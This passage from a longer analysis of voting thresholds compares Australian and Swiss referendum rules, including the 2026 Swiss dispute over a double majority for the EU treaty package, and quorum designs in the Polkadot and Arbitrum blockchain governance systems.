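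### Why most Australian defeats had nothing to do with the states

Of Australia's 37 defeated proposals, 32 lost the national vote. In 2023, for example, about 60% of voters and all six states rejected a proposal to create an Indigenous advisory body called the Voice. Most voters opposed these 32 proposals, so a minority did not block them.

Referendums on Australia's state constitutions have succeeded about four times as often as those on the national constitution. Kildea (2025) uses this record to challenge the common explanation that Australians dislike changing constitutions. Since 1977, voters have approved eight of nine state referendums, while all nine proposals to amend the national constitution have failed.

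This contrast must come mostly from what governments proposed and how the parties campaigned, rather than from the double majority. Only one of the nine national proposals, the 1984 attempt at simultaneous elections, won the popular vote, so the other eight would have failed under a simple majority too. However, a government that expects to lose in the states may also hold back proposals that would have won the popular vote.

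Compulsory voting makes these results easier to interpret than Swiss ones. The figures in Electoral Geography's *Australia. Referendum, 1984* show turnout of 92% in 1977 and 94% in 1984. About 45% of everyone on the electoral roll voted for the 1984 proposal. In a country with voluntary voting and a 50% participation quorum, its opponents could have defeated it by staying home. In Australia they had to turn up, though they could hand in a blank or spoiled ballot, as nearly 5% of voters did that year for whatever reason. Doing so didn't help them because there was no quorum.

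Compulsory voting also makes it harder for a minority to pass a proposal. The organised group of 120 in the first section wins because 780 people stay home. If they all had to vote, the group would lose by 600 to 400, wherever its members live. It could still persuade people who know little about the question, but it could no longer win because they were absent. Australia gets this protection from its turnout, not from the requirement to win four states. That requirement can only block a proposal that has already won a national vote in which nearly everyone took part.

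## The dispute over which threshold applies to Switzerland's EU treaties

In 2026 the Swiss parliament argued over whether the country's new treaties with the EU need a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. Most of the politicians involved already knew whether they wanted the treaties and had a fair idea of how each threshold would affect the chances of approval.

The package, known as Bilaterals III, updates agreements, including those on free movement and transport, that give Switzerland access to parts of the EU's single market. It adds agreements on electricity, food safety and health. Le News' *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026) explains that the package also creates procedures for updating the agreements as EU law changes.

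### What the constitution says about treaties

Under Article 140 of the constitution, three things must go to a vote of both the people and the cantons: constitutional amendments, certain urgent laws without a constitutional basis, and membership of "organisations for collective security" or "supranational communities" (Schmid 2024, *Das «ungeschriebene» obligatorische Staatsvertragsreferendum*). Other important treaties fall under Article 141. They go to a vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days, and they then need only a popular majority.

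The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, wants the treaties to need only a popular majority. It argues that the current constitution provides for an optional referendum on the package, according to Südostschweiz's *Bundesrat will weiterhin kein Ständemehr für EU-Verträge* (2026). The Federal Office of Justice provisionally concluded, in an opinion the Council commissioned in 2024, that the treaties would not amount to joining a supranational community.

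Supporters of a double majority reply that the list is incomplete. The government's *Ergebnisbericht Vernehmlassung* notes that some legal scholars think a treaty needs the consent of the cantons whenever it is comparable in importance to the constitution. They call this unwritten rule a referendum *sui generis*, or "of its own kind". Schmid observes that people usually see it as a strength of Swiss direct democracy that the law settles in advance when a referendum applies.

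### Three precedents and a counterexample

The case for the unwritten rule rests on the votes of 1920, 1972 and 1992. The table lists them with four other votes on international agreements. In 2000 and 2005 the cantonal count had no legal effect.

| Year | Subject | Threshold used | Yes vote | Cantons for | Cantons against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | League of Nations | Double majority | 56.3% | 11.5 | 10.5 |
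| 1972 | Free trade with the European Communities | Double majority | 72.5% | 22 | 0 |
| 1986 | United Nations | Double majority | 24.3% | 0 | 23 |
| 1992 | European Economic Area | Double majority | 49.7% | 7 | 16 |
| 2000 | First package of EU agreements | Popular majority | 67.2% | 21 | 2 |
| 2002 | United Nations | Double majority | 54.6% | 12 | 11 |
| 2005 | Schengen and Dublin agreements | Popular majority | 54.6% | 11 | 12 |

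In 1919 the Federal Council proposed a new constitutional article on the League of Nations. A parliamentary committee thought the article unnecessary but kept the double majority because the treaty mattered so much. One of its spokesmen, Alois de Meuron, conceded that this was legally rather debatable. The double majority nearly kept Switzerland out of the League in the 1920 vote. Supporters won Appenzell Ausserrhoden by 191 votes, and if 96 of them had voted no instead, the cantons would have tied at 11 each and the treaty would have failed.

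The 1972 vote is weak evidence of a legal duty. The Federal Council said that a treaty had to go to the people and cantons if it deeply changed the structure of the state or fundamentally changed foreign policy. It found that the free-trade agreements did neither, but still submitted them to a double majority.

The vote on the European Economic Area (EEA) is the best precedent, because Schmid considers it the only one of the three to take place under essentially the present rules. The EEA would have brought Switzerland into the single market in return for adopting much of its law. *Obligatorisches Referendum für völkerrechtliche Verträge mit Verfassungscharakter* (Bühlmann 2025) reports that government and parliament both judged the treaty to have constitutional character. Anyone who accepts that judgement can fairly ask why another agreement on adopting EU law should face a lower threshold.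 One answer is that the EEA covered the whole single market, while the new package covers selected parts of it.

The Schengen and Dublin agreements, on border checks and asylum, are a precedent for an optional referendum. Under them, Switzerland is also expected to adopt new EU rules in their field, but parliament held that they did not profoundly change the Swiss state and left them to an optional referendum. Of the seven votes in the table, only the Schengen and Dublin vote would have had a different result under the other threshold. The EEA would have failed under either threshold.

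In 1920, 1972 and 1992 the Federal Council supported the treaty and still accepted the higher threshold, so governments have not always chosen the threshold that suited them. In 2020 it told parliament that the double majority for important treaties was already part of unwritten law, but in 2026 it said that the legal conditions for applying one to this package were not met. The two positions are compatible if the package is less important than the EEA was, which supporters of a double majority dispute.

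### Raising the threshold by adding a clause

In May 2026 a committee of the Council of States, the upper house, proposed a way to avoid the argument about unwritten law. It would add a transitional provision to the constitution that approves the treaties and lets the Federal Council ratify them (Marjanović 2026, *EU deal before the ballot box*). Any constitutional amendment needs a double majority, so the treaties would need one too.

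The committee also had a legal reason. Article 121a, which voters added to the constitution in 2014, requires Switzerland to control immigration itself. Schmid had warned that parts of the package, such as its rules on EU citizens' residence rights, might conflict with that article. A later constitutional provision would take precedence and remove the conflict. If the conflict is real, the constitution arguably has to change anyway, so the higher threshold follows from the content of the treaties; otherwise, the amendment's main effect is to raise the threshold for approving them.

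This technique works for almost any proposal. A sponsor can lower a project's numerical impact score by splitting the project, and a parliamentary majority can raise a Swiss proposal's threshold by attaching a constitutional clause. The clause would change the proposal's legal category but not its practical effects.

An amendment could also help the treaties. If it passed, they would have explicit constitutional backing, and opponents could no longer cite Article 121a against them. In 2021, when parliament debated a general rule for treaties, Hans-Ueli Vogt of the Swiss People's Party (SVP) opposed sending more of them to a double majority because he thought approval would give them too strong a position against purely Swiss constitutional law.

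### What parliament decided in 2026

The Council of States was due to settle the threshold in June. Instead it voted 24 to 20 to send the question back to committee, as Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate postpones decision on EU treaty package vote* (2026) reports. It could have chosen an optional referendum, a mandatory one based on unwritten law, or the constitutional amendment. In August the Federal Council rejected the last two.

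At the end of September the Senate backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). On 30 September it voted by 23 to 17, with three abstentions, to require the cantons' consent (*EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*, 2026). It supported both writing this requirement into the treaty legislation and the separate constitutional amendment.

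The threshold for the main part of the package, the stabilisation part, also affects the health agreement. The stabilisation part contains the updated market agreements. The health agreement is a separate decision, but Südostschweiz's *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut* (2026) reports that it depends on the stabilisation part. If the cantons reject the market agreements, Switzerland also loses the health agreement, even if voters support it.

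Two committees of the National Council, the lower house, gave opposite advice. On 16 November the political institutions committee recommended a mandatory referendum by 14 votes to 11. Two days later the foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, recommended an optional one by 15 to 10. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that the foreign affairs committee also rejected the constitutional amendment by 16 to 8, with one abstention, so at least one of its members wanted the double majority but not the amendment.

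On 7 December the National Council voted 120 to 70, with five abstentions, to debate the stabilisation part in detail, according to Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten*. That vote did not decide which threshold applies. If the National Council chooses a popular majority, the bill goes back to the Council of States, because the two chambers have to agree on one text.

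### How much support the cantons would require

At the end of October, Kleinschmidt (2026) reported in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* that, according to new calculations, the treaties would need close to 58% of the popular vote to be reasonably sure of winning the cantons. Below that, the cantonal count would be tight.

A simple model shows what such a figure implies. Rank the cantons from most to least favourable and add up their votes in that order. The canton that takes the total past 11.5 is the decisive one. Let g be the national yes share minus the yes share in that canton. If support rises or falls equally everywhere, a proposal wins the cantons when its national share is above

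50% + g.

A requirement of 58% means that the decisive canton is about eight points less favourable than the country. In 2002 the gap was under 4.6 points, since 54.6% of the vote was enough to win the cantons. In 2005 it was over 4.6 points, since the same share would have lost them. On that record, 55 or 56% might be enough. But EEA membership won only seven cantons with almost half the vote, so a wider gap is plausible in a vote on the single market. The gap also depends on where each side campaigns, which nobody can know before the vote.

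The choice of threshold decides the outcome only if the yes vote ends up between 50% and about 58%. All ten popular majorities that the cantons have blocked fell within this range, and so did the Schengen vote. A politician who expected a yes vote of 45% or 65% would have no tactical reason to care which threshold applied.

### Do positions on the threshold follow positions on the treaties?

Views on the threshold largely match views on the treaties. The SVP, which calls the package a "treaty of submission", has sought for over twenty years to require a cantonal majority for more treaties. In the foreign affairs committee, 15 members approved the main part of the package and 15 chose the lower threshold. The totals do not show whether they were the same 15, but most of them probably were.

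But opponents of the treaties could not have won the other votes alone. In the 46-member Council of States, 15 members opposed the package and two voted neither for nor against it. Even if all 17 wanted the double majority, at least six of the 23 votes for it came from members who had backed the package. The political institutions committee probably also had members who backed the package but wanted the double majority. About 36% of the National Council members who voted in December opposed debating the package. A 25-member committee with the same balance would have nine opponents, five fewer than the 14 members who recommended the higher threshold.

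These members may value the cantons' say for its own sake. The Council of States gives small cantons far more weight than their share of the population would. In 2020 and 2021, before negotiators drafted this package, it supported a general rule on which treaties need the cantons' consent. Andrea Caroni, an FDP senator from Appenzell Ausserrhoden, proposed such a rule in 2015, arguing that parliament should not decide case by case.

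A member who supports both the treaties and the double majority may also want a result that opponents will accept, or may want credit for both positions. The vote totals don't distinguish between these motives, but they do show that a minority opposed to a proposal can raise the threshold for passing it with the help of members who want it to pass.

### A rule written in advance

Parliament could have settled the question before this package existed. In 2020 the Federal Council proposed a constitutional amendment based on Caroni's idea. It would have required a double majority for any treaty that needed a change to the constitution or contained provisions of constitutional rank, such as rules on fundamental rights or on the division of powers between the federal government and the cantons.

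The Council of States approved the bill by 27 votes to 12. The National Council refused to take it up, by 140 votes to 50 in May 2021 and by 114 to 69 in December. Gerhard Pfister, speaking for the committee majority, said that no definition could satisfactorily separate the treaties that needed a double majority from the rest. Social Democrats objected that the bill gave the cantons too much power.

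Even then, parliament had some idea of what the rule would affect. Bühlmann notes that responses to the government's consultation already reflected the argument over an earlier framework agreement with the EU, which Switzerland abandoned in 2021. The parties also divided much as they do over Europe. The SVP supplied nearly all the votes for the bill in May, while the Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals opposed it as blocs in December. The Centre party split, and most FDP members voted against the bill despite their group's recommendation.

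The table shows how four possible rules would apply to the present package. The third is an alternative that the Council of States considered in 2021, and the fourth is an SVP proposal that the National Council rejected by 121 votes to 59, according to Hirter.

| Rule | Threshold for the package | What parliament would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Article 140 as a complete list | Probably popular majority | Whether Switzerland is joining a supranational community |
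| The 2020 bill | Disputed | Whether the treaties conflict with Article 121a or contain provisions of constitutional rank |
| Double majority for treaties of great political significance | Disputed | How significant the treaties are |
| Double majority for every treaty now open to an optional referendum | Double majority | Whether the treaties are open to an optional referendum |

The 2020 bill would have settled whether an unwritten rule exists, but not the argument over Article 121a. Switzerland has no constitutional court to rule on that point, so the same politicians would have had to decide it. A test of political significance would have left them almost as much freedom as they have now.

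The SVP's rule would have left the least room for argument, but it would have put many minor treaties to a compulsory vote. In 2009 campaigners submitted an initiative to extend compulsory votes to a narrower set of treaties, with 108,579 valid signatures according to the Bundesrat (2010). Three quarters of voters and every canton rejected it in 2012. The newer Compass Initiative would require a double majority for treaties that commit Switzerland to adopting important foreign law. Its sponsors submitted the signatures in 2025, months after negotiators had settled the substance of the EU package, so it too is partly an attempt to influence the present dispute.

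Precise rules can also exclude the most important treaties. In 1921 the Swiss introduced an optional referendum on treaties that had no time limit or lasted more than 15 years. The authorities took this to exclude any treaty that Switzerland could cancel, and until 1977 fewer than 5% of treaties qualified. According to Schmid, the rule would not have covered the League of Nations treaty, which the Swiss had voted on in 1920.

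None of the four rules would stop parliament from attaching a constitutional amendment to a treaty. As long as every amendment needs the cantons' consent, a majority in parliament can choose the higher threshold this way, even if a written rule prevents it from choosing one that is too low.

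## Polkadot's thresholds by type of proposal and time

Swiss politicians can argue over which threshold a treaty faces because people apply the rules, but in many blockchain organisations software applies them. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and most blockchains have digital tokens that people can buy and sell. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders vote on software changes and on spending from a common treasury.

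Polkadot, whose token is the DOT, is one of the largest of these organisations. It tells its users that developers cannot ignore referendums, because the network carries out approved proposals automatically. Parity, the company that does most of Polkadot's development, counted more than 1,200 referendums in the early part of the current system, which began in 2023. About 81% of them concerned the treasury.

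### Votes by the token

Voting power on Polkadot depends on how many tokens (DOT) people hold and how long they agree not to sell them. According to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov*, a token counts as a tenth of a vote without a lock, and as one vote if its holder locks it for seven days. Each doubling of that period adds a vote, up to six votes for 224 days. Someone who locks 10 DOT for 224 days has 60 votes, and can outvote two people who hold 35 DOT between them but have 50 votes because their locks are shorter.

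A long lock may show that a voter cares about the network's future, but people who had no plans to sell give up little by locking their tokens. They can also keep earning rewards on the locked tokens.

Voting by token also changes what counts as a minority. If ten people hold 600 of 1,000 tokens and 400 people hold one each, the ten can win every majority vote, although they are only 2.4% of the holders. One complaint in *Introduce quadratic funding to the polkadot treasury spending*, a community proposal, is that a few "whales" (very large holders) decide most referendums. Counting people instead would be difficult, because one person can open many accounts at almost no cost. When votes are counted by token, splitting tokens across accounts gains nothing.

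### A majority requirement that fell as turnout rose

Polkadot's first system had no quorum. Let Y be the votes for a proposal, Z the votes against, T the number of tokens that took part and E the number in existence. Parity's code for the rule passes a proposal from the public when

Z/√T < Y/√E.

Yes votes therefore had to outnumber no votes by a factor of more than √(E/T). At 25% turnout the factor is √4, so a proposal needed more than twice as many yes votes as no votes.

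| Turnout | Yes votes needed for each no vote | Yes share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | More than 5 | 83.3% |
| 25% | More than 2 | 66.7% |
| 50% | More than 1.41 | 58.6% |
| 75% | More than 1.15 | 53.6% |
| 100% | More than 1 | 50% |

In the first section's electorate of 1,000, the organised group of 120 loses to 100 opponents, because at 22% turnout it would need 214 votes. Even 50 opponents would defeat it. The proposal with 250 supporters passes whether or not its 100 opponents vote.

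Opponents could never gain by staying home if every token had the same weight. Turnout is then Y + Z, and the left side of the rule is Z/√(Y + Z). Its rate of change as Z grows is

(Y + Z/2) / (Y + Z)^(3/2),

which is always positive, while the right side does not depend on Z. Each extra no vote therefore makes the condition harder to meet. It does raise turnout, which lowers the required majority, but this effect is always the smaller one. If no votes grow by 1%, turnout grows by at most 1% and its square root by only about half a percent.

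Locks created an exception. Kusama's *Governance V1*, an archived page from Polkadot's sister network, defines turnout as the number of voting tokens before any multiplier. If 185 of 1,000 tokens vote yes and 100 vote no, all with the basic lock, the proposal narrowly fails. If the holders of another 50 tokens vote no without locking them, they add 50 to turnout but only 5 to the votes against, and the proposal passes.

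The multipliers could also help a minority to block a proposal. In an example from Kusama, two people with 600 of 1,500 tokens (40%) vote yes with a basic lock. One person with 150 tokens (10%) votes no with a longer lock that triples their weight. The weighted count is 600 to 450, but the proposal fails because it needed 637 yes votes at a turnout of 50%.

A small group of opponents had the most power when few people voted. If holders of 1% of the tokens supported a proposal, holders of just over 0.1% could defeat it. Opponents had to vote, though, because a proposal that nobody voted against could pass with almost no support. Supporters could respond to opposition by recruiting more voters.

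The threshold depended on turnout and on who had made the proposal, not on the stakes. If the network's elected council of 13 backed a proposal unanimously, the rule worked in reverse, and opponents needed a large majority to stop it. At 25% turnout, 90 yes votes could defeat 160 no votes. The reasoning was that low turnout matters less when elected experts have already examined a proposal. If only a majority of the council agreed, a simple majority of votes decided.

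### Thresholds by track

The current system, OpenGov, abolished the council and sorts proposals into categories called *tracks*. Polkadot's *Origins and Tracks* describes this as fitting the process "to the impact of proposed changes". Each track gives a proposal certain powers and sets the thresholds it has to meet. Proposals on the most powerful track, Root, can replace the network's entire software. Others can only spend money, up to a limit. A proposal's impact score is therefore its track, which depends on its powers or the sum it requests.

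Other blockchain organisations use simpler or quite different rules, including Arbitrum's higher quorum for constitutional changes, Compound's fixed quorum and Nouns' quorum that rises with opposition. On Polkadot the thresholds fall as the vote goes on. A proposal has to pass two tests, and each has its own falling curve:

- *Approval* is the yes share of yes and no votes, with the lock multipliers.
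- *Support* is the number of tokens that vote yes or choose to abstain, without multipliers, as a share of all tokens in existence.

If the network had 100 DOT, with 10 voting yes at four times their weight, 5 voting no at twice their weight and 20 abstaining, approval would be 40 out of 50, or 80%, and support would be 30%.

The support test is close to an approval quorum, since votes against a proposal do not count towards it. Polkadot Wiki explains that otherwise someone voting against a popular proposal could make it pass. Opponents therefore gain nothing by not voting, whatever multiplier they use. Abstentions do count towards support, so a holder who wants to stay neutral has to avoid voting at all.

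A proposal passes once it has met both thresholds continuously for a set confirmation period. If new no votes push it below either threshold, the period starts again. A last-minute surge of yes votes therefore does not end the vote at once, which gives opponents some time to respond.

### Waiting instead of winning more votes

On Root, the support threshold starts at 50% and falls in a straight line. Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins* gives it as 48.2% after one day, 25% after 14 days and almost zero after 28. On the spending tracks it drops steeply at first and then levels off. *OpenGov Treasury Proposals* prints those curves from the code for Kusama, whose settings were similar to Polkadot's. With x as the fraction of the 28 days that has passed, the support thresholds are approximately

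Root: 0.5 × (1 − x)

Small Spender: 0.00789 / (x + 0.01554) − 0.00777.

After a week, Root requires support of 37.5% and Small Spender requires 2.2%. After two weeks, they require 25% and 0.75%. Both support requirements end at zero, and a proposal then needs only a majority of the votes cast.

The next table shows how long a proposal with a given level of support has to wait for the support threshold to fall to that level. The proposal also has to meet the approval threshold.

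| Track | Most it can do | Wait with 10% support | Wait with 1% support | Wait with 0.1% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Spender | Spend 10,000 DOT | 1.6 days | 12 days | 24.8 days |
| Medium Spender | Spend 100,000 DOT | 2.7 days | 16 days | 26.0 days |
| Big Spender | Spend 1 million DOT | 4.7 days | 20 days | 26.9 days |
| Root | Replace the software | 22.4 days | 27.4 days | 27.9 days |

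With 1% support, a small grant must wait 12 days and a change to the whole network about 27. With 0.1% support, the difference is only three days. A high-stakes proposal with little support must therefore wait longer than a low-stakes one, but by the end it needs hardly any more support.

The organised group of 120 could therefore still win. With 120 yes votes to 100 no votes, it has 12% support and 54.5% approval. On the Small Spender track, the approval threshold falls to 54.5% after about 15 days. On Root, the support threshold alone delays approval of the proposal until day 21. If nobody else votes, the proposal eventually passes on either track, whereas it would have failed under the old rule.

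Delay protects the other 780 only if some of them use the time to find out about the proposal and vote. Each still has little incentive to, for the reasons Olson gave. According to *OpenGov Treasury Proposals*, Polkadot's founder, Gavin Wood, expected some whales to vote no on every referendum by default, so that nothing would pass by accident. Supporters would then have to outvote the whales to pass anything, so a few large holders would in effect set an informal quorum.

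Polkadot's Technical Fellowship, a body of experts, can send urgent proposals to a faster track with the same powers as Root. This track requires only 20% support after the first day, compared with 48.2% on Root, but its threshold never falls below 5%. A minimum matters more when voters have less time to notice a proposal.

### Choosing a track

Proposers choose their own track, but the software stops them from using one that lacks the authority for what they want to do. For example, a Small Spender proposal cannot pay out more than 10,000 DOT. Polkadot's spending tracks are not based on how many people a project affects or how hard it would be to undo, so they avoid most of the argument over scoring in Montenegro's design.

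A sponsor who wants 100,000 DOT could still split the request into ten of 10,000. With 1% support, each would wait 12 days, instead of 16 for the single request. In Montenegro's design, splitting lowers the quorum, but on Polkadot it only saves a few days, because the support thresholds on both tracks end at zero. The sponsor would also have to put down ten deposits and win ten votes.

Opponents of a referendum can try to stop it through two other tracks. Referendum Canceller can end the vote, and Referendum Killer can also confiscate its deposits. Votes on both tracks start quickly, and their thresholds fall faster than usual. A blocking minority could in principle use these tracks, but it would first have to win a vote on one of them.

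### A campaign for minimum support

In 2025 a group called the Polkadot Ecosystem Agents proposed in *OpenGov Adjustments* that the spending tracks should have minimum levels of support, so that no proposal could pass with almost none. The minimums would rise with the amount of money. This would be an impact-scaled approval quorum, except that abstentions also count towards the minimum.

In the *OpenGov Adjustments* discussion on Polkadot's forum, a participant called ChrawnnaCorp applied the first draft to the last 20 approved proposals on each track. Most would have failed, and the group lowered its figures.

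| Track | Typical support | Minimum in first draft | Approved proposals that would still have passed | Minimum in final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Spender | 0.55% | 0.5% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Medium Spender | 0.45% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Big Spender | 0.66% | 1% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Treasurer, up to 10 million DOT | 0.98% | 1.5% | 20% | 1% |

The first column of figures shows that winning proposals typically have the support of less than 1% of all tokens. The holders of the other tokens would not necessarily have voted against them. ChrawnnaCorp saw more cause for concern on the Medium Spender track, where 12 of the 20 proposals won with less than 75% of the votes, and nine of those 12 had support below 0.5%.

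Even the final version would have defeated a typical Big Spender proposal unless its sponsors found more voters. It would also have given sponsors a new reason to split requests, since small requests would each need 0.5% instead of 0.75%. Opponents still could not have exploited it by boycotting the vote. Voters approved the idea, but the vote was only advisory, and in October 2026 Bhatt and colleagues still described thresholds that end at zero.

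### How fast the threshold should fall

Bhatt and colleagues used Polkadot to test the model from the second section, in which a planner gains a reward R for carrying out what the majority wants and loses κ for each day of delay. The planner first treats every possible split of opinion as equally likely, then updates that belief as votes arrive. The economists find the best rule by working backwards from the last day, when the planner has to accept whichever side is ahead. For each earlier day, they compare the value of deciding with the value of waiting another day.

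One example in the paper has seven voters and three days. A correct decision is worth 10, and each day's delay subtracts 0.5. If the count is three to one, the leading side has a 13/14 probability of being the true majority, so deciding immediately is worth 9.29. On the first day, waiting is worth 9.20, so the planner decides. With the same count on the second day, the planner waits. Waiting is then worth 9.41 because most of the remaining votes should arrive on the last day, which is only one day away.

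The required lead can therefore rise as the deadline approaches, but Bhatt and colleagues prove that it falls steadily if the expected number of new votes never increases from one day to the next.

Their approximate rule is easier to read when solved for the lead. With ρ = R/κ, the planner should stop when

d ≥ √(c · s · (1 − s/ŝ)), where c = 2 log ρ − 2 log log ρ.

In the main illustration, R is 100, κ is 0.001 and the planner expects 159 votes (ŝ), so c is about 18.1. After 80 votes (s), the required lead (d) is √(18.1 × 80 × 0.497), or about 27. Because 80 is even, the lead must be even too, so the closest result that ends the vote is 54 to 26.

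| Votes so far | Lead required | Closest result that ends the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8 | 19 to 1 |
| 40 | 23.3 | 32 to 8 |
| 80 | 26.8 | 54 to 26 |
| 120 | 23.1 | 72 to 48 |
| 150 | 12.4 | 82 to 68 |

The required lead is largest about halfway through. Early on, a smaller lead is an overwhelming share of the votes, and near the end too few votes remain to overturn it. The formula implies a quorum, because the lead cannot exceed the number of votes. With these figures, even a unanimous vote cannot end before 17 people have taken part. If ρ is 1,000 instead of 100,000, ten are enough.

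Bhatt and colleagues find that the formula tracks the exact rule closely in this illustration. The formula gives the stakes much less influence than Polkadot's designers did. Raising ρ a hundredfold increases the required lead by only about a third (see the second section), while on Polkadot, Root requires 17 times as much support as Small Spender after a week. Lead and support are different measures, but in both systems the effect of higher stakes disappears at the deadline.

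### The test on Polkadot's votes

Because ρ is hard to estimate, Bhatt and colleagues restate their rule as a tolerance for error. A planner might accept a 2% chance of carrying out the minority's preference. They collected 1,824 referendums from June 2023 to October 2025 and kept 952. The ones they removed included referendums whose sponsors had asked voters to reject them because of a mistake. They used the older half of the remaining referendums to set the rule, then replayed the votes in the newer half to see when the rule would have stopped them.

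| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the final count | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

At a tolerance of 2%, the rule decided the median referendum on day 11, when about 60% of eventual voters had voted. Its decision differed from the final count in eight of 466 cases. Part of the time saved probably comes from rejections, because Polkadot can approve a proposal early but cannot reject one until the deadline, while the new rule can do both early.

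The test does not show whether higher stakes should mean higher thresholds, because Bhatt and colleagues used the same tolerance for every track. They also left Root out of the replay, because it handles one proposal at a time and the queue distorts the timing. The evidence therefore covers how a threshold should fall over time, but not on Root, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Two of the three economists work for Parity and the third for Morpho, a blockchain lending company. They set the rule using older votes and tested it on newer ones, which limits how far they could have fitted it to the results, whatever their interest in the outcome.

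### Counting accounts instead of tokens

The eight differences are measured against a count that gives each account one vote. Polkadot instead counts tokens, multiplied according to how long voters agree to lock them. Bhatt and colleagues report that the official result differs from the choice of the majority of accounts in about 17% of referendums. Counting accounts instead of tokens would therefore change far more results than stopping votes early would.

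Counting accounts instead of tokens is meant to show what most voters prefer, since a person with a million tokens has one preference. This works for past votes, when extra accounts gave nobody extra influence. If the rule became binding, a large token holder could open hundreds of accounts and vote from each. Montenegro only partly solves this identity problem.

The test's electorate is also much smaller than the number of DOT holders. Bhatt and colleagues set it at 496 accounts, the highest turnout in any referendum in the older half of the data. The rule can estimate what those regular and occasional voters want, but it gives no information about holders who never vote, and worries about low turnout are largely about them.

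### Voters who choose when to vote

The model leaves out strategy and treats early voters as a fair sample of the rest, but the calibration suggests they are not. With the settings for a 2% tolerance, about 117 accounts are expected to have voted by day 11, and ending the vote then would require a split of about 84 to 33. If early voters were a random sample, a much smaller lead would identify the majority almost every time. Bhatt and colleagues needed a strict threshold to keep errors down on real votes, and they treat that strictness as a measure of how unrepresentative early voters are.

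People who know the rule might also time their votes around it. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a minority too small to win early could wait for the threshold to fall. By day 25, about 156 accounts should have voted, and a result of 86 to 70 would be enough to pass the proposal. If 139 accounts have split 69 for and 70 against by then, 17 supporters who have held back can vote together and end the referendum in their favour three days early. If they had voted on day 5, their opponents would have seen their votes and had more than three weeks to respond.

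The opposite tactic is to vote early. Under the fitted pattern, about 70 accounts have voted by day 5, and a group that gets its members to vote quickly could end the vote with a result of about 63 to 7. People who planned to vote later would lose their chance. Opponents could also use this tactic, since the rule allows early rejection, whereas Polkadot's present system gives supporters the full 28 days to find more votes.

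A confirmation period like Polkadot's would weaken both tactics but lose some of the time saved. As another remedy, Bhatt and colleagues suggest letting randomly chosen groups of voters take part one after another. Nobody could then infer what people want from the order of votes, and no faction could choose when to vote, though members of each group could still decide not to vote. They also propose a field trial that would apply the new rule to a random selection of low-stakes referendums and keep the old deadline as a safeguard.

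## Arbitrum's higher quorum for constitutional changes

Polkadot's support thresholds fall towards zero as a vote goes on. Arbitrum, another blockchain organisation with one vote per token, set its quorums as fixed percentages, but the number of tokens needed to meet them kept rising without any vote to raise it.

Arbitrum runs two networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain they depend on for security. Holders of its token, ARB, vote on two kinds of proposal. Constitutional proposals change the software or the organisation's rules, while non-constitutional ones mostly spend treasury money. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* gives the original quorums as 5% of "votable" tokens for constitutional proposals and 3% for the rest. Votes for a proposal must also outnumber votes against it.

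The impact score is therefore a legal category, unaffected by the sum of money involved. In October 2026 a vote opened on adding 100 million ARB, 1% of all tokens in existence, to an incentive programme, according to EconoTimes' *ArbitrumDAO Starts On-Chain Vote on 100 Million Arbitrum (ARB) Plan* (2026). A grant of 10,000 ARB would face the same quorum.

### Which votes and which tokens count

As on Polkadot, votes for a proposal and abstentions count towards the quorum, but votes against do not, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* (2025).

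The quorum was hard to reach because it was a percentage of all votable tokens, most of which could not be used to vote. Votable tokens are all ARB except those that belong to the Foundation, those that nobody has claimed, and those whose owners have opted out. But a token can be used to vote only after its holder delegates it, to themselves or to a representative called a delegate. In spring 2025, holders had delegated only about 364 million of the roughly 4.3 billion votable tokens, so a quorum of 5% of votable tokens was 59% of delegated tokens.

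More tokens become votable every month as lock-up periods end, whether or not their owners delegate them. The Foundation estimated that this would add 54 million ARB a year to a constitutional quorum of 4.5% if nobody opted out. But delegated voting power rose only from 353 million ARB in January 2024 to 364 million in May 2025, according to a comment in the forum discussion *[Constitutional] AIP*.

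### Unanimous votes that nearly failed

In early 2025 delegates voted on BoLD, an upgrade that lets anyone help check transactions on the main network. ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional AIP] Activate Arbitrum BoLD + Infura Nova Validator Whitelist* records almost no opposition, yet the upgrade cleared the quorum by only 9 million votes. The forum thread *AIP* gives slightly different totals, which put the margin at 5 million. The table compares the BoLD vote with two later constitutional votes, both about the quorum itself.

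| Vote | Quorum | For | Abstain | Against | Margin over quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD upgrade, early 2025 | 201.6M | 210.7M | 0.01M | 0.01M | 9.1M |
| Cut in the quorum, July 2025 | 214.6M | 215.7M | 19.0M | 6.3M | 20.1M |
| New base for the quorum, March 2026 | 218.9M | 247.9M | 0.01M | 0.4M | 29.0M |

The first two votes reached the quorum so late that the software extended the voting period. In July 2025, the votes in favour, not counting abstentions, exceeded the quorum by only 1.1 million.

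Let A be the tokens that would vote yes or abstain if all the usual participants took part, and Q the quorum. A group of these participants can block the proposal by staying away if it holds more than A − Q, which is a share of

1 − Q/A.

For BoLD this share was 4.3%, or 2.5% on the forum's figures. It was 8.6% in July 2025 and 11.7% in March 2026. The delegate Entropy warned in *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* that two or three of the largest delegates would soon be able to block a proposal by not voting. This could happen even if they didn't oppose it, for example if they were on holiday during the vote.

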